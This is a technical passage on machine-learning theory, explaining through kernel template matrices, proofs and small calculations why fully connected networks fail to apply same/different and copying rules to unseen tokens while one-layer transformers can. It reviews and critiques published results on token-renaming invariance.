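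Three tables record this information. Let X be the matrix with one row per position of x and one column per vocabulary item, where each row has a one in the column of its token and zeros elsewhere. Define Y the same way for y. Entry (s, t) of XXᵀ is one if positions s and t of x hold the same token, and zero otherwise. YYᵀ is the corresponding table for y, and XYᵀ compares the positions of x with those of y. An invariant kernel is a function of these three tables.

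A pair of two-token strings has four positions, which can be divided into groups of equal tokens in 15 ways. Because K(x, y) = K(y, x), the kernel must have the same value for some of these divisions, which leaves at most 11 distinct values. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 2.5 billion two-token strings, and these 11 values determine the kernel for every pair of them.

### Renaming one string alone

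A stronger condition is that K(x, y) stays the same when one renames x and leaves y alone. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (2023) defines an invariant kernel this way, with K(x, y) = K(τ(x), τ′(y)) for any two transformations τ and τ′ in a group. *Sample-efficient Bayesian Optimisation Using Known Invariances* (2024) calls the joint condition simultaneous invariance and calls a kernel that meets the stronger one totally invariant.

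*Representing and Learning Functions Invariant Under Crystallographic Groups* (2023) proves that a kernel is invariant in each argument separately if and only if every function in its space is invariant. A method with a kernel that is invariant to renaming tokens in this way would always give AA and BB the same output. That is correct for the same/different task, but the method could not learn that "Paris" and "London" call for different answers.

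Joint invariance allows the learned function to depend on token names. The letter-matching kernel in the first section is jointly invariant, yet after training on AA and AB it gave different predictions for BB and CC. The kernel treats all letters alike, so the difference comes from the training set, which contains B but not C. A jointly invariant kernel can memorise facts about particular tokens, as a language model must, so it is not guaranteed to learn a rule about templates.

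### The template matrix

To see what else the kernel needs, consider training strings that share no tokens with each other or with the test string. Let the templates be z₁, …, z_r. Fill the placeholders of zᵢ with one set of tokens and those of zⱼ with another, so that the two sets do not overlap and contain none of the tokens in the templates. The template matrix N has the kernel value of these two strings as its entry Nᵢⱼ. Because of joint invariance, it doesn't matter which tokens one chooses. Guan and Bradic (2026), in *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter*, call the symmetry a "quotient device" for this reason, since it reduces a kernel between strings to a small table between templates. For the same/different task,

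N = [K(AA, BB) K(AA, BC); K(BC, AA) K(AB, CD)]

When the vocabulary is very large, averaging K over all ways to fill one string's placeholders also gives N, because almost every choice avoids the other string's tokens.

Kernel ridge regression produces a weighted sum of similarities to the training strings. Let cⱼ be the total weight on the training strings from template zⱼ. A new string that matches zᵢ has similarity Nᵢⱼ to each of those strings, so its prediction is

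f(new string from zᵢ) = Σⱼ Nᵢⱼcⱼ

The predictions for all r templates therefore form the vector Nc. If N is nonsingular, every set of labels can be produced by some choice of c. Otherwise, some sets of labels cannot be produced by any c, and more training data from the same templates does not help. If N has rank one, for example, the vector of predictions is always a multiple of one fixed vector. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that kernel ridge regression with an invariant kernel and a nonsingular N learns the label of every template, given enough sufficiently varied examples.

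### Why fully connected networks fail

Suppose the network is fully connected and its input is the rows of X laid end to end. With the usual random weights, its kernel depends only on the inner products of the inputs. Each input has squared length T, and the inner product of two inputs is the number of positions where the strings agree, so

K(x, y) = κ(number of positions s with x_s = y_s)

for some function κ. This kernel is invariant under renaming. But strings without shared tokens agree nowhere, so every entry of N is κ(0), and N has rank one. CC and CD then have the same similarity to every training string, and the network must give them the same output.

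This argument assumes that the kernel stays fixed, but Boix-Adserà and colleagues show that a fully connected network also fails to learn the rule when its features can change, for templates made only of placeholders. The first layer has a separate set of weights for each token at each position. If a token never occurs in training, its inputs are always zero and its weights receive no gradient from the data. They keep their random starting values, which have the same distribution for every unseen token. The output therefore has the same distribution, and so the same average a, on every string of unseen tokens. If two templates have labels y and y′, their expected squared errors are at least (a − y)² and (a − y′)², respectively. The larger of these is at least (y − y′)²/4. For labels +1 and −1, this bound is 1, which is the error of a model that always outputs zero.

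The theorem holds after any number of steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with any learning rates. The proof also works for Adam, another common optimiser. A large enough fully connected network has weights that solve the task, but the theorem implies that training does not find them.

Earlier work had reached the same conclusion for identity rules. Tupper and Shahriari (2016), in *Which Learning Algorithms Can Generalize Identity-Based Rules to Novel Inputs?*, gave formal criteria for when a learner must fail, and Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, reduced the argument to one line. Let L(D, w) be the output on the word w after training on the data D, and let τ be a transformation of words. If applying τ to both the data and the test word leaves the output unchanged, and if τ also leaves the data unchanged, then

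L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w)

For two-letter words, let τ swap Y and Z in the second position only. If neither letter occurs in training, τ leaves the data unchanged and turns YY into YZ, so the learner must give YY and YZ the same rating.

This argument does not apply to a transformer, which uses the same embedding for a token at every position. Its symmetry swaps Y and Z at both positions, which turns YY into ZZ. Those two words should have equal ratings, and nothing forces YZ to have the same rating. A fully connected network fails because it has too much symmetry. Renaming the tokens independently at each position does not change how it learns.

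Brugiapaglia and colleagues tested fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers on this task, using 24 words with equal letters and 48 with different ones, and repeated each experiment 40 times. When the letters were encoded with separate input units or as random orthogonal vectors, the networks showed no sign of distinguishing YY and ZZ from YZ and ZY. They did somewhat better when each letter was a 26-bit code with three ones, rating YY and ZZ higher on average. With these codes, swapping Y and Z is no longer an orthogonal transformation of the input, so the theorem does not apply. Boix-Adserà and colleagues tested another remedy on a similar task, giving the network XXᵀ as an extra input.

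### The kernel of a one-layer transformer

Boix-Adserà and colleagues derive the kernel of the one-layer transformer described in the first section, in which every string ends with the same special token and only the last layer learns. Two constants matter here. The inverse temperature β multiplies the attention scores before the softmax, and γ sets the size of the position vectors relative to the token embeddings. In the infinite limit, the attention layer has the kernel

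K_attn(X, Y) = E[a(X)ᵀ(XYᵀ + γ²I)a(Y)],  a(X) = softmax(βg(X))

where g(X) lists the end token's score with each position of x. The scores of the two strings are jointly Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix

[XXᵀ + γ²I  XYᵀ + γ²I; YXᵀ + γ²I  YYᵀ + γ²I]

The MLP then turns this into the kernel of the whole network,

K_trans(X, Y) = E[φ(u)φ(v)]

where φ is the activation function, and u and v are Gaussian with variances K_attn(X, X) and K_attn(Y, Y) and covariance K_attn(X, Y).

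This is a case of the infinite-head formula of Hron and colleagues. The query always comes from the end token, so the query factor in the covariance of the scores is the constant 1 + γ², which we can absorb into β.

The formulas depend on the tokens only through XXᵀ, XYᵀ and YYᵀ, so the kernel is invariant under renaming. If the strings share no tokens, XYᵀ is zero apart from the entry for the end token. The kernel can then distinguish templates only through XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which enter as covariances of the attention scores. A fully connected network's kernel has no such covariances. In AA both positions hold the same token, so their scores differ only because of the position vectors, and attention divides almost evenly between them. In AB the scores are nearly independent, so one position usually gets more attention than the other.

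### A calculation for the same/different task

We can compute N by hand for the templates αα and αβ if we leave out the end token. Each string then has two positions, and XYᵀ is zero for strings that share no tokens. This calculation and its numbers are not from the paper by Boix-Adserà and colleagues.

Start with a layer that uses βg(X) itself as the attention weights, without a softmax. The average in K_attn is then β² times the sum of the squared entries of XYᵀ + γ²I, which is 2β²γ⁴ for every pair of strings without shared tokens. The template matrix of the attention layer is constant, so it has rank one. An MLP with the activation function φ(u) = cos(b₁u + b₂) cannot repair this. Boix-Adserà and colleagues give the Gaussian average for this function in closed form:

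K_trans(X, Y) = ½ exp(−b₁²[K_attn(X, X) + K_attn(Y, Y)]/2) · [exp(b₁²K_attn(X, Y)) + cos(2b₂) exp(−b₁²K_attn(X, Y))]

The second bracket is the same for all entries of N, and the first exponential is a product of one number for each template, so N still has rank one. Its entries differ because K_attn(X, X) is larger for AA than for AB, but the predictions for the two templates always have the same sign, even though their labels have opposite signs.

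Now restore the softmax. With two positions, the attention weights of x are p and 1 − p, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−βΔ)) is the logistic function of β times the difference Δ between the two scores. If the weights of y are q and 1 − q, then

a(X)ᵀa(Y) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

The variance of Δ is 2γ² for αα and 2 + 2γ² for αβ. Both strings use the same position vectors, so their score differences have covariance 2γ² even though they share no tokens. If γ is small, the average of (p − ½)(q − ½) is about this covariance times β²tᵢtⱼ, where t is the average slope of the logistic function over the distribution of βΔ. The entries of the attention layer's template matrix are therefore

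Nᵢⱼ ≈ γ²(½ + 4β²γ²tᵢtⱼ)

For αα, Δ is close to zero, where the logistic function is steepest, so t is about 0.25. For αβ, Δ varies more and often falls on the flatter parts of the curve, so at β = 1 the average slope is only about 0.18. Because these slopes differ, N is nonsingular. But the term that separates the templates is tiny. With β = 1 and γ = 0.1,

N ≈ 0.01 × [0.5025 0.5018; 0.5018 0.5013]

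The eigenvalues are about 0.01 and 0.0000009. The larger one's eigenvector is close to (1, 1), which gives both templates the same label, and the smaller one's is close to (1, −1), which gives them opposite labels. A cosine MLP does not remove the problem, because the smaller eigenvalue is still proportional to γ⁴ for small γ.

### Why a nearly singular N requires many examples

Suppose that n/2 training strings come from each template and that no two of them share a token. Every entry of the Gram matrix off the diagonal is then an entry of N. The diagonal entries K(x, x) are larger, and the excess acts like an additional ridge penalty. Let δ be this excess plus the penalty itself, treated as equal for both templates. If the labels lie along an eigenvector of N with eigenvalue μ, their learnability on new tokens is

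nμ/(nμ + 2δ)

which reaches one half at n = 2δ/μ. In the example K_attn(x, x) is about 1 for AA and 0.64 for AB, so δ is about 0.8 even without a ridge penalty. A network that feeds the attention output directly into the trained layer needs about 160 strings to learn half of a label that both templates have in common. To learn half of the difference between them, it needs nearly two million.

This estimate is too pessimistic because it leaves out the end token. Every string contains the end token, so XYᵀ is no longer zero, and the kernel can compare how much the end token attends to itself. That amount depends on whether the other two tokens are equal, even without position vectors. Numerical integration at β = 1 and γ = 0 gives eigenvalues of about 0.31 and 0.0003, so N is still close to singular. This implies that a few thousand strings are needed, which is a lot for a rule as simple as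 "same or different".

Experiments agree with this qualitatively. Boix-Adserà and colleagues found that a transformer generalises to unseen tokens when only its last layer is trained, but needs more examples and more passes through the data than when all its weights are trained. Larger starting weights in the attention layer helped. They conjecture that large scores push the softmax towards its extremes, which gives more weight to features that depend on relations between tokens. The formula for N supports this explanation. Larger attention weights correspond to a larger β, and raising β from 1 to 8 lowers the average slope for αβ from 0.18 to about 0.03. The smaller eigenvalue of N then grows by a factor of about 630, as long as γ is small enough for the approximation to hold. Guan and Bradic also trained only the last layer of one-layer transformers, with a classification loss, and found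 that the standard architecture can handle unseen tokens but needs a large sample.

The size of N⁻¹ also appears in the error bound of Boix-Adserà and colleagues. They propose making N less singular by adding a multiple of the identity to the product of the query and key matrices, which increases the influence of XXᵀ on the scores.

### Nonsingularity for other sets of templates

Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that the template matrix of K_trans is nonsingular for any finite set of templates that end in the special token, provided no string matches two of them. The result holds for almost all values of β, γ, b₁ and b₂, and the proof treats the MLP and the attention layer separately.

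For the MLP they use the cosine activation with b₂ = π/4. The term with cos(2b₂) then vanishes, which leaves

K_trans(X, Y) = ½ exp(−b₁²[K_attn(X, X) + K_attn(Y, Y) − 2K_attn(X, Y)]/2)

Let M be the template matrix of the attention layer. With two templates, the determinant of N is a positive number times

exp(b₁²[M₁₁ + M₂₂]) − exp(2b₁²M₁₂)

This is nonzero whenever M₁₁ + M₂₂ differs from 2M₁₂, a much weaker condition than requiring M to be nonsingular. With r templates, the determinant has r! such terms, one for each permutation τ of the templates. Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent functions of b₁², so the terms cannot cancel for all b₁ if the sum of the Mᵢᵢ differs from the sum of the Mᵢτ₍ᵢ₎ for every τ other than the identity. The determinant is an analytic function of b₁ and b₂, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. An analytic function that is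 not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of area zero, so the determinant is nonzero for almost every choice of b₁ and b₂.

It remains to show that the sums differ. K_attn has no closed form because of the softmax, but it is analytic in β and γ. It is therefore enough to find one derivative at β = γ = 0 in which the two sums differ. Boix-Adserà and colleagues go through the derivatives in stages, up to the sixth in β combined with the fourth in γ. If the sums agree at a given stage, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that each template and its partner must have some property in common:

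1. They contain the same ordinary tokens, equally often.
2. These tokens stand at the same positions.
3. They have the same number of pairs of positions with equal tokens.
4. Each position has the same number of positions equal to it.
5. They have the same XXᵀ.

If two templates pass all five stages, they have the same ordinary tokens at the same positions and their placeholders repeat in the same pattern, so they match the same strings. No string matches two different templates, so each template must be its own partner.

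In the same/different calculation without the end token, M₁₁ + M₂₂ − 2M₁₂ is about 4β²γ⁴(t₁ − t₂)², which becomes β⁶γ⁴/16 when β is also small. This is of the same order as the derivative in the last stage and shows how weakly XXᵀ can affect the kernel when β and γ are small.

The exceptions to "almost all" can matter. With γ = 0, the network has no position vectors. Both αβα and αββ contain one token twice and another once, so when the tokens are new, their rows in N are identical and the network cannot learn to tell them apart.

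Boix-Adserà and colleagues chose the cosine because its Gaussian average has a closed form, and they conjecture that most non-polynomial activation functions would also work. The proof gives no lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of N, so it does not determine how many examples a particular set of templates requires.

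## Guarantees for strings made of unseen tokens

If the template matrix N is nonsingular, some choice of weights on the training strings gives the right prediction for every template. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that training with squared error finds weights close to these, even though real training strings share tokens with each other. Guan and Bradic prove a counterpart for classification.

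### The regression theorem

Each training string comes from a random template with random tokens in its placeholders. Its label is the template's label plus Gaussian noise. The theorem uses the diversity ρ to measure how varied the tokens are. The diversity is one divided by the largest probability, over all templates and tokens, that a given token fills one of a given template's placeholders.

With 1,000 equally likely tokens, a given token appears in an αα string with probability 0.001 and in an αβ string with probability 0.002, so ρ = 500. Diversity can be low even when the vocabulary is large. If one variable name appears in a fifth of the strings from some template, ρ is at most 5.

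The theorem is about the infinitely wide one-layer transformer of the previous section, in which only the last layer learns. Let x be a string that matches a template with label y_z, and let f(x) be the prediction of kernel ridge regression from n training strings. Then

|f(x) − y_z| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + C√(1/ρ)

with probability at least 1 − δ − e^(−cn). Here δ is a failure probability that one can choose, and the positive constants c and C depend on the task and the network's settings. More examples reduce the first term because the label noise averages out. Only more varied tokens reduce the second, so a million strings with the same few names would not help.

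The guarantee applies to one string at a time. But if only unseen tokens fill a template's placeholders, the kernel's invariance makes the prediction exactly the same for every resulting string, so a guarantee for one holds for all of them.

### Why ridge regression averages the labels of a template

Suppose first that no two strings share a token that fills a placeholder. If we sort the training strings by template, the Gram matrix consists of blocks. Every entry in the block for templates zᵢ and zⱼ is Nᵢⱼ, except for entries on the matrix's diagonal. A new string from zᵢ also has similarity Nᵢⱼ to every training string from zⱼ, so its similarities match those of any training string from zᵢ, apart from that string's similarity to itself.

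Let M be the Gram matrix with the diagonal entries also replaced by entries of N. Let u be the vector with entry 1/nᵢ for each of the nᵢ training strings from zᵢ and zero for all others. Multiplying M by u averages identical columns, so k(x) = Mu. If the penalty λ is small compared with the nonzero eigenvalues of M, then

f(x) = yᵀ(M + λI)⁻¹Mu ≈ yᵀu

This is the average label of the training strings from zᵢ. The approximation requires N to be nonsingular, because otherwise M would erase part of u and ridge regression could not recover that part.

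In real data some strings share tokens, but this affects at most on the order of n²/ρ of the n² pairs. Sharing tokens changes a pair's entry in the Gram matrix by a bounded amount, so the total change to the matrix has a norm of order n/√ρ at most. The prediction then changes by at most order n/(λ√ρ), which gives the second term of the theorem if λ is proportional to n.

That choice of λ leaves a gap in the published proof. Ridge regression multiplies each component of the prediction by ν/(ν + λ), where ν is an eigenvalue of M. These eigenvalues grow in proportion to n. If λ does too, the factor does not approach one as n grows. With a single template, N = 1, label 1 and λ = n/10, the prediction is 0.91 for every n. The gap arises because the proof's bound on the shrinkage omits a factor of √n, the norm of the label vector.

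A penalty that grows more slowly than n repairs the argument. The shrinkage is of order λ/n, and the changes to the Gram matrix contribute 1/λ + n/(λ√ρ). Setting λ = n(ρ^(−1/4) + n^(−1/2)) then gives

|f(x) − y_z| ≤ C√(log(1/δ)/n) + Cρ^(−1/4)

So the error still goes to zero as n and ρ grow, but halving the second term takes sixteen times the diversity instead of four. A tighter proof may recover the published rate.

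### Which conditions limit the claim

Disjoint templates, a cosine activation and squared error all look like technical assumptions. Boix-Adserà and colleagues used squared error because the trained function then has a closed formula. For the more common activation max(0, u), Guan and Bradic give a sufficient condition for N to be positive definite. For every template, there must be a positive probability that a random unit responds more strongly to that template, on average, than to all the others combined. This condition is demanding, and they do not verify it for particular templates.

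Training only the last layer is a much more serious restriction. The attention weights come from random matrices that never change, so the theorem does not cover trained attention. It also does not cover networks with several attention layers. It assumes unlimited width and does not specify how wide a real network must be. In the experiment that trained only the last layer, Boix-Adserà and colleagues used 64 heads per layer and 10,000 passes through the data, compared with 16 heads and 1,000 passes in their standard setting, which trains all weights.

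The theorem also assumes that unseen tokens have random embeddings. Unused tokens in the Gemma 3 models have nearly identical embeddings, and Lazić and colleagues found that fine-tuning these models is considerably slower with unseen tokens.

The unspecified constant C can be very large. Even if no two strings share any tokens, the second term of the bound is C‖N⁻¹‖/n, where ‖N⁻¹‖ is one divided by the smallest eigenvalue of N. With the eigenvalue of 0.0003 from the previous section, ‖N⁻¹‖ is about 3,300, so the bound is useful only with thousands of examples.

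### The ideal classifier on templates

Most classifiers train with logistic loss instead of squared error. For labels +1 and −1, kernel logistic regression minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢf(xᵢ))) + (λ/2)‖f‖²

where ‖f‖² is the same measure of a function's size as in ridge regression, and λ is now a penalty per example.

Guan and Bradic compare the trained classifier with an ideal one that works on templates instead of strings. It gives each template a score g_a and minimises

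Σ_a p_a log(1 + e^(−y_a g_a)) + (λ/2) gᵀN⁻¹g

where p_a is the share of training strings that come from template a. The product y_a g_a is the margin, which is positive when the score has the right sign. They prove that if N is positive definite, a small enough λ makes every margin larger than any chosen value.

How small λ must be depends on N. For the nearly singular matrix from the previous section, 0.01 × [0.5025 0.5018; 0.5018 0.5013], with the two templates equally common, a large λ makes the scores proportional to the differences between the columns, 0.0007 for αα and 0.0005 for αβ. Both are positive, so the classifier mislabels αβ. The αβ score has the correct sign only when λ falls below about 0.0002, and a margin of one for both templates requires a λ of about 0.0000001.

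### What the entropy dual supplies

For squared error, the coefficients of the trained function solve a linear system, and the proof compares the solutions for two Gram matrices. For logistic loss there is no such formula. The trained function is

f(x) = (1/λn) Σᵢ cᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x),  cᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ)))

where cᵢ is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label for example i. The coefficients depend on the function, which in turn depends on the coefficients.

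Guan and Bradic avoid this circularity with a second minimisation problem, the dual, which has the same coefficients as its solution. The cᵢ minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ [cᵢ log cᵢ + (1 − cᵢ) log(1 − cᵢ)] + (1/2λn²) Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼyᵢyⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The expression in square brackets is the negative entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability cᵢ. Its second derivative is 1/(cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)), which is at least 4. The objective therefore curves upwards by at least a known amount in every direction, so a small change in the Gram matrix can move its minimum only slightly.

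Let G be the actual Gram matrix and M the ideal one, and let k and m be the actual and ideal similarities of a new string to the training strings. The score of the new string then differs from its ideal score by at most

κ²‖G − M‖/(4λ²n) + ‖k − m‖/(λ√n)

where κ² is a bound on the entries of k and m. Training strings that share tokens with each other contribute to the first term, and those that share tokens with the new string contribute to the second. Because of the factor 1/λ², this bound conflicts with the need for a small penalty. At λ = 0.0002, 1/(4λ²) is about six million, so even a slight change in the Gram matrix makes the bound larger than any margin the classifier could have.

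### Collisions between strings

Two strings collide if they share a token that fills a placeholder in at least one of them. If they do not collide, their kernel value equals the corresponding entry of N. Off the diagonal, G therefore differs from M only where strings collide. Guan and Bradic record the collisions in a collision graph, which has one vertex for each string, coloured by template, and an edge between every two strings that collide.

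They work out the collision rates for the same/different task. With 20 equally likely tokens, αβ uses each token with probability 2/20, so ρ = 10. The chance that two strings collide depends on their templates:

| Templates of the two strings | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|
| αα and αα | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| αα and αβ | 2/20 = 0.10 |
| αβ and αβ | 1 − (18 × 17)/(20 × 19) ≈ 0.19 |

Two data sets can therefore have the same diversity but different numbers of collisions. About 6% of all pairs collide if 90% of the strings come from αα, compared with about 18% if 90% come from αβ. Among 100 strings, that is roughly 300 collisions in the first case and 870 in the second, although ρ is 10 in both.

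The way tokens combine matters too. Suppose the 20 tokens form ten fixed pairs, and every αβ string uses the two tokens of one pair. Each token is as common as before, so ρ is still 10. The chance that two αβ strings collide falls from 0.19 to 0.10, but strings that collide now always share both tokens.

Collisions also do more damage when they concentrate on a few strings. If a variable in one program is named "print", and "print" is an ordinary token of another template, the program collides with every string from that template. Suppose each collision changes the kernel value by one. Nine collisions between separate pairs of strings give ‖G − M‖ = 1, but nine that all involve the same string give 3.

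Effects with opposite signs can also cancel. Guan and Bradic illustrate this with the templates αβα and αββ, each filled with the token pairs (a, b), (a, c), (d, b) and (d, c). Of the sixteen combinations of a string from one template with a string from the other, twelve share at least one token. Suppose that sharing the first token of the pair raises the kernel value by one and sharing the second lowers it by one. The kernel value then changes for eight combinations, but the changes for each string add up to zero. To first order, a collision affects the classifier through the product of G − M with the vector of values cᵢyᵢ. In the ideal problem cᵢ is the same for all strings of one template, so these collisions have no first-order effect on the scores.

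The main theorem uses such differences to guarantee correct labels. With r templates, the rarest of which has probability p, the score of a new string differs from its ideal score by at most a number B, with probability at least 1 − re^(−np/8) − δ. When this holds and the ideal margin is larger than B, the classifier labels the string correctly. B is the smallest of five bounds, each suited to a different pattern of collisions. One uses the number of collisions per string, and another allows for cancellation. A second theorem bounds B in terms of the probabilities of single collisions and of two collisions that involve the same string. For more than two labels, the same argument applies to the difference between the correct label's score and each other label's score.

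Guan and Bradic computed B for eight small data sets with between 12 and 48 training strings. In three of these, ρ was the same and each template had 12 strings:

| Collisions between training strings | Collisions with the test string | B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.0011 |
| 8, partly cancelling | 2 | 0.0022 |
| 12, partly cancelling | 2 | 0.0022 |

A bound that used only ρ would treat the three alike. These cases illustrate the formulas but do not test them on a network, because Guan and Bradic assigned the effect of each collision by hand instead of computing it from a transformer's kernel. Each template also starts with its own ordinary token, which is enough to identify the label, so the task does not require comparing placeholders. Guan and Bradic also compared B with the ratio of placeholders to diversity, which was between 0.125 and 1 in the eight cases. This comparison means little,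 because B depends on λ and the size of the kernel, while the ratio does not.

### The synthetic experiments

Guan and Bradic also trained transformers on several template tasks. The main classification task was to tell αβα from αββ. The n training strings used an alphabet of n tokens, and the 100 test strings used a separate alphabet of 100 tokens. One set of runs used n = 16, 64, 256, 1,024 and 4,096, with 2,048-dimensional token vectors and two repetitions. Another varied n from 4 to 2,048 and the vector dimension from 64 to 4,096, with five repetitions.

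The experiments compared standard attention with versions that add a trainable multiple of the identity to the query–key matrix product, the value–output matrix product, or both. Standard transformers did worse in the appendix than in the main text, failing across a wide range of widths and sample sizes. The query–key change had the largest effect on classification, improving accuracy from the smallest training sets onwards, as the theory of N suggests. The value–output change mattered more for tasks whose answer is an unseen token. Using both gave the best results overall.

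It is unclear whether these experiments test the theorem. The main text describes one-layer transformers in which only the last layer is trained, but the appendix lists two layers, no weight decay, and an optimiser that updates all the weights, including the query and key matrices. If the appendix is right, the kernel could have changed during training, and the objective lacked the penalty that the theorem requires.

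The design also can't separate the effects of sample size and diversity, because the alphabet has n tokens for n training strings. With two placeholders, the diversity ρ is n/2, so it grows with the sample size. The chance of a collision is about 4/n, so each string collides with about four others at every sample size. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also used as many tokens as training strings. A test of the collision graph's role would have to fix n and ρ and change only how the tokens combine.

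### New names without learned attention

The theorems show that a network can apply a rule to unseen tokens even if its attention weights learn nothing. Success on such tokens therefore doesn't prove that a transformer has learned an internal procedure for handling variables.

The theory also partly fits the differences in difficulty between tasks. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all the weights of two-layer transformers on random templates of length five, performance improved quickly as they allowed more ordinary tokens in the templates. If two templates contain different ordinary tokens, the kernel can separate them directly, without the weak effect of repeated placeholders on the attention scores. Longer templates and more kinds of placeholder made the tasks harder.

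The theory does not determine how much data a trained transformer needs. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (Tong and Pehlevan, 2025) measured how much the amount of data needed can depend on whether the kernel changes. They trained two-layer fully connected networks to decide whether two vectors of d numbers are identical, and tested them on new vectors. Unlike the fully connected networks of the previous section, these can solve the task, because each symbol has the same random vector in both positions.

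When the kernel stayed nearly fixed, the number of different training symbols needed for high accuracy grew with d, at worst in proportion to d². This may be because the inner product of the two vectors is a sum of only d of the d² possible products of coordinates, and the initial kernel gives no extra weight to those d. At d = 128, that is 128 relevant products out of about 16,000. When training changed the features substantially, the networks needed far fewer symbols, and their accuracy did not depend on d. A data requirement calculated from the initial kernel can therefore be much too high for a network that learns features.

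Larger transformers did not always do better, either. When Boix-Adserà and colleagues trained all the weights on 1,024 strings from αβα and αββ, smaller embedding dimensions generally gave better results on unseen tokens, although the theorem applies only as the embedding dimension goes to infinity.

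## The failure to copy unseen tokens, and a modified attention layer that can

The guarantees in the previous section are for tasks with fixed labels, such as +1 for two equal tokens. A language model outputs a token instead, and the correct one is often a token from the prompt. Boix-Adserà and colleagues proved that a wide attention layer does not begin to learn to repeat a token missing from its training data. They also showed that one extra trainable number per head removes this obstacle.

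### When the output must follow the renaming

The simplest copying task has the single template α with label α. The training examples might be A with answer A, B with answer B and C with answer C, and the test is whether the network answers D with D.

In the same/different task, renaming the tokens of a string leaves the correct label unchanged, so the target function is invariant. In the copying task, the answer has to change along with the input. This property is called equivariance. If F(x, j) is the score that a network gives to token j as the answer to x, equivariance means

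F(π(x), π(j)) = F(x, j)

for every permutation π of the vocabulary.

The symmetry of random embeddings does not determine whether a network will copy new tokens. Training treats two unseen tokens D and E alike, so F(D, D) has the same distribution as F(E, E), and F(D, E) has the same distribution as F(E, D). The network copies D only if F(D, D) is larger than F(D, E), which the symmetry allows but does not guarantee.

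Işık and Li build equivariance into the architecture. Their transformer processes the input once for each symbol that can be renamed. In each pass, one shared vector marks the positions of that symbol and another marks the positions of all the others. That pass produces the symbol's score as an answer. None of these symbols has its own learned vector, so renaming them only reorders the passes. To measure how far equivariance holds in ordinary networks, they rename the symbols in an input in several ways, undo the renaming in each answer, and count the different answers that remain. The measure is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if they all differ.

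### Why the first updates do not teach copying

The network of Boix-Adserà and colleagues has one attention layer and no MLP. Its embeddings are tied, meaning that the vector w_j represents token j in the input and also scores j as an answer. With only one position, the softmax always gives a weight of 1, so

F(x, j) = w_j · M(w_x + γp)

where p is the position vector, γ sets its size, and M is the sum of the products W_O W_V over all heads.

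At a large embedding dimension d, all scores start near zero, so each of the V tokens in the vocabulary has probability 1/V. A gradient step on the example (x, x) with cross-entropy loss then changes M, up to a constant, by

ΔM = η(w_x − w̄)(w_x + γp)ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of all token vectors. On the new input D, the scores change by

ΔF(D, j) = η [w_j·(w_x − w̄)] [(w_x + γp)·(w_D + γp)]

Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so the second bracket is γ², which comes entirely from the position vector that x and D share. The first bracket is 1 − 1/V if j is the training token x, and −1/V otherwise. The step therefore raises the score of x as an answer to D and slightly lowers the score of D itself. With V = 100, γ = 1 and one step averaged over A, B and C, the scores of A, B and C rise by 0.32η and the score of D falls by 0.01η. If γ = 0, none of these scores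 change.

To copy D, the network would need M to grow in the direction w_D w_Dᵀ, but the training examples only move it in directions such as w_A w_Aᵀ. Changes to the token and position vectors do not help either. In the limit, the NTK between two different inputs is a constant if the two output tokens are the same and zero if they differ, so it does not connect outputting A for input A with outputting D for input D.

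The theorem states that the rate of change of the test loss tends to zero as d grows, for any learning rates that keep the fall in training loss bounded. But the calculation in the paper's appendix gives a rate of C/V, where C is positive if the network uses position vectors. The loss on D therefore rises slightly at first, unless the vocabulary is very large.

The limit keeps the number of training tokens n fixed while d grows. A rough estimate, which is not in the paper, shows why this matters. If we ignore the position vector and w̄, the average first update is proportional to the sum of w_x w_xᵀ over the training tokens. The update raises the score for copying an unseen token about n/(n + d − 1) times as much as for a training token. With 1,024 training tokens, this ratio is 0.89 at d = 128 and 0.20 at d = 4,096. When there are many more tokens than dimensions, the sum is close to a multiple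 of the identity matrix, which copies any token, seen or unseen.

### From the first instant to a full run

The theorem describes the first instant of training. If the NTK stayed at its initial value, the failure would last throughout training. All unseen tokens would receive identical updates as possible answers, so the network could never give D a higher probability than E on the input D, and D's probability would never exceed 1/V. But Boix-Adserà and colleagues scale the initial weights to let features change, so the initial kernel does not determine the rest of training.

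The theorem's network also lacks a standard transformer's skip connection, which adds each position's input to the layer's output. With tied embeddings, a skip connection would bias the network towards repeating the current token before any training. Most tasks instead require copying a token from an earlier position, which the skip connection would not help with.

Lazić and colleagues studied the problem over full training runs. They trained ten-layer transformers on logic puzzles with rules such as "If A then B", and the network wrote out its reasoning before answering. The training symbols came from sets of 150 to 9,600 tokens, and the test symbols from 100 tokens that never occurred in training. Standard transformers solved puzzles with familiar symbols but failed even when the only new symbol was the one in the question. They had learned not to write unseen tokens, and either ignored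 the new symbol or replaced it with a familiar one. The first gradient step shows the same tendency, raising the scores of training tokens and lowering those of all other tokens.

The collapse of unseen tokens' vectors described earlier adds to the problem later in training. Lazić and colleagues added heads that pass input token vectors directly to the output. With 600 or more training symbols, networks with these heads solved the puzzles with one new symbol early in training, but only the network trained on 9,600 symbols still did so at the end. When every symbol was new, these networks failed for all four sizes of training set. Freezing the embeddings at their random starting values allowed networks to handle new symbols even without the extra heads. Resetting the embeddings every 100 steps also worked, given enough different training symbols or the extra heads. *Dual Process Learning*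 (2024), which used the simpler task of labelling parts of speech, also reports near-perfect results with random token vectors after such resets, including on outputs that were new tokens.

Freezing the embeddings is not a practical remedy for a general language model. Lazić and colleagues found that in small models trained on web text, freezing them raised the loss considerably, while the copying heads lowered it slightly.

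### Two extra parameters per head

Boix-Adserà and colleagues propose two changes to each attention head, with a trainable number for each:

- W_QᵀW_K becomes W_QᵀW_K + aI
- W_O W_V becomes W_O W_V + bI

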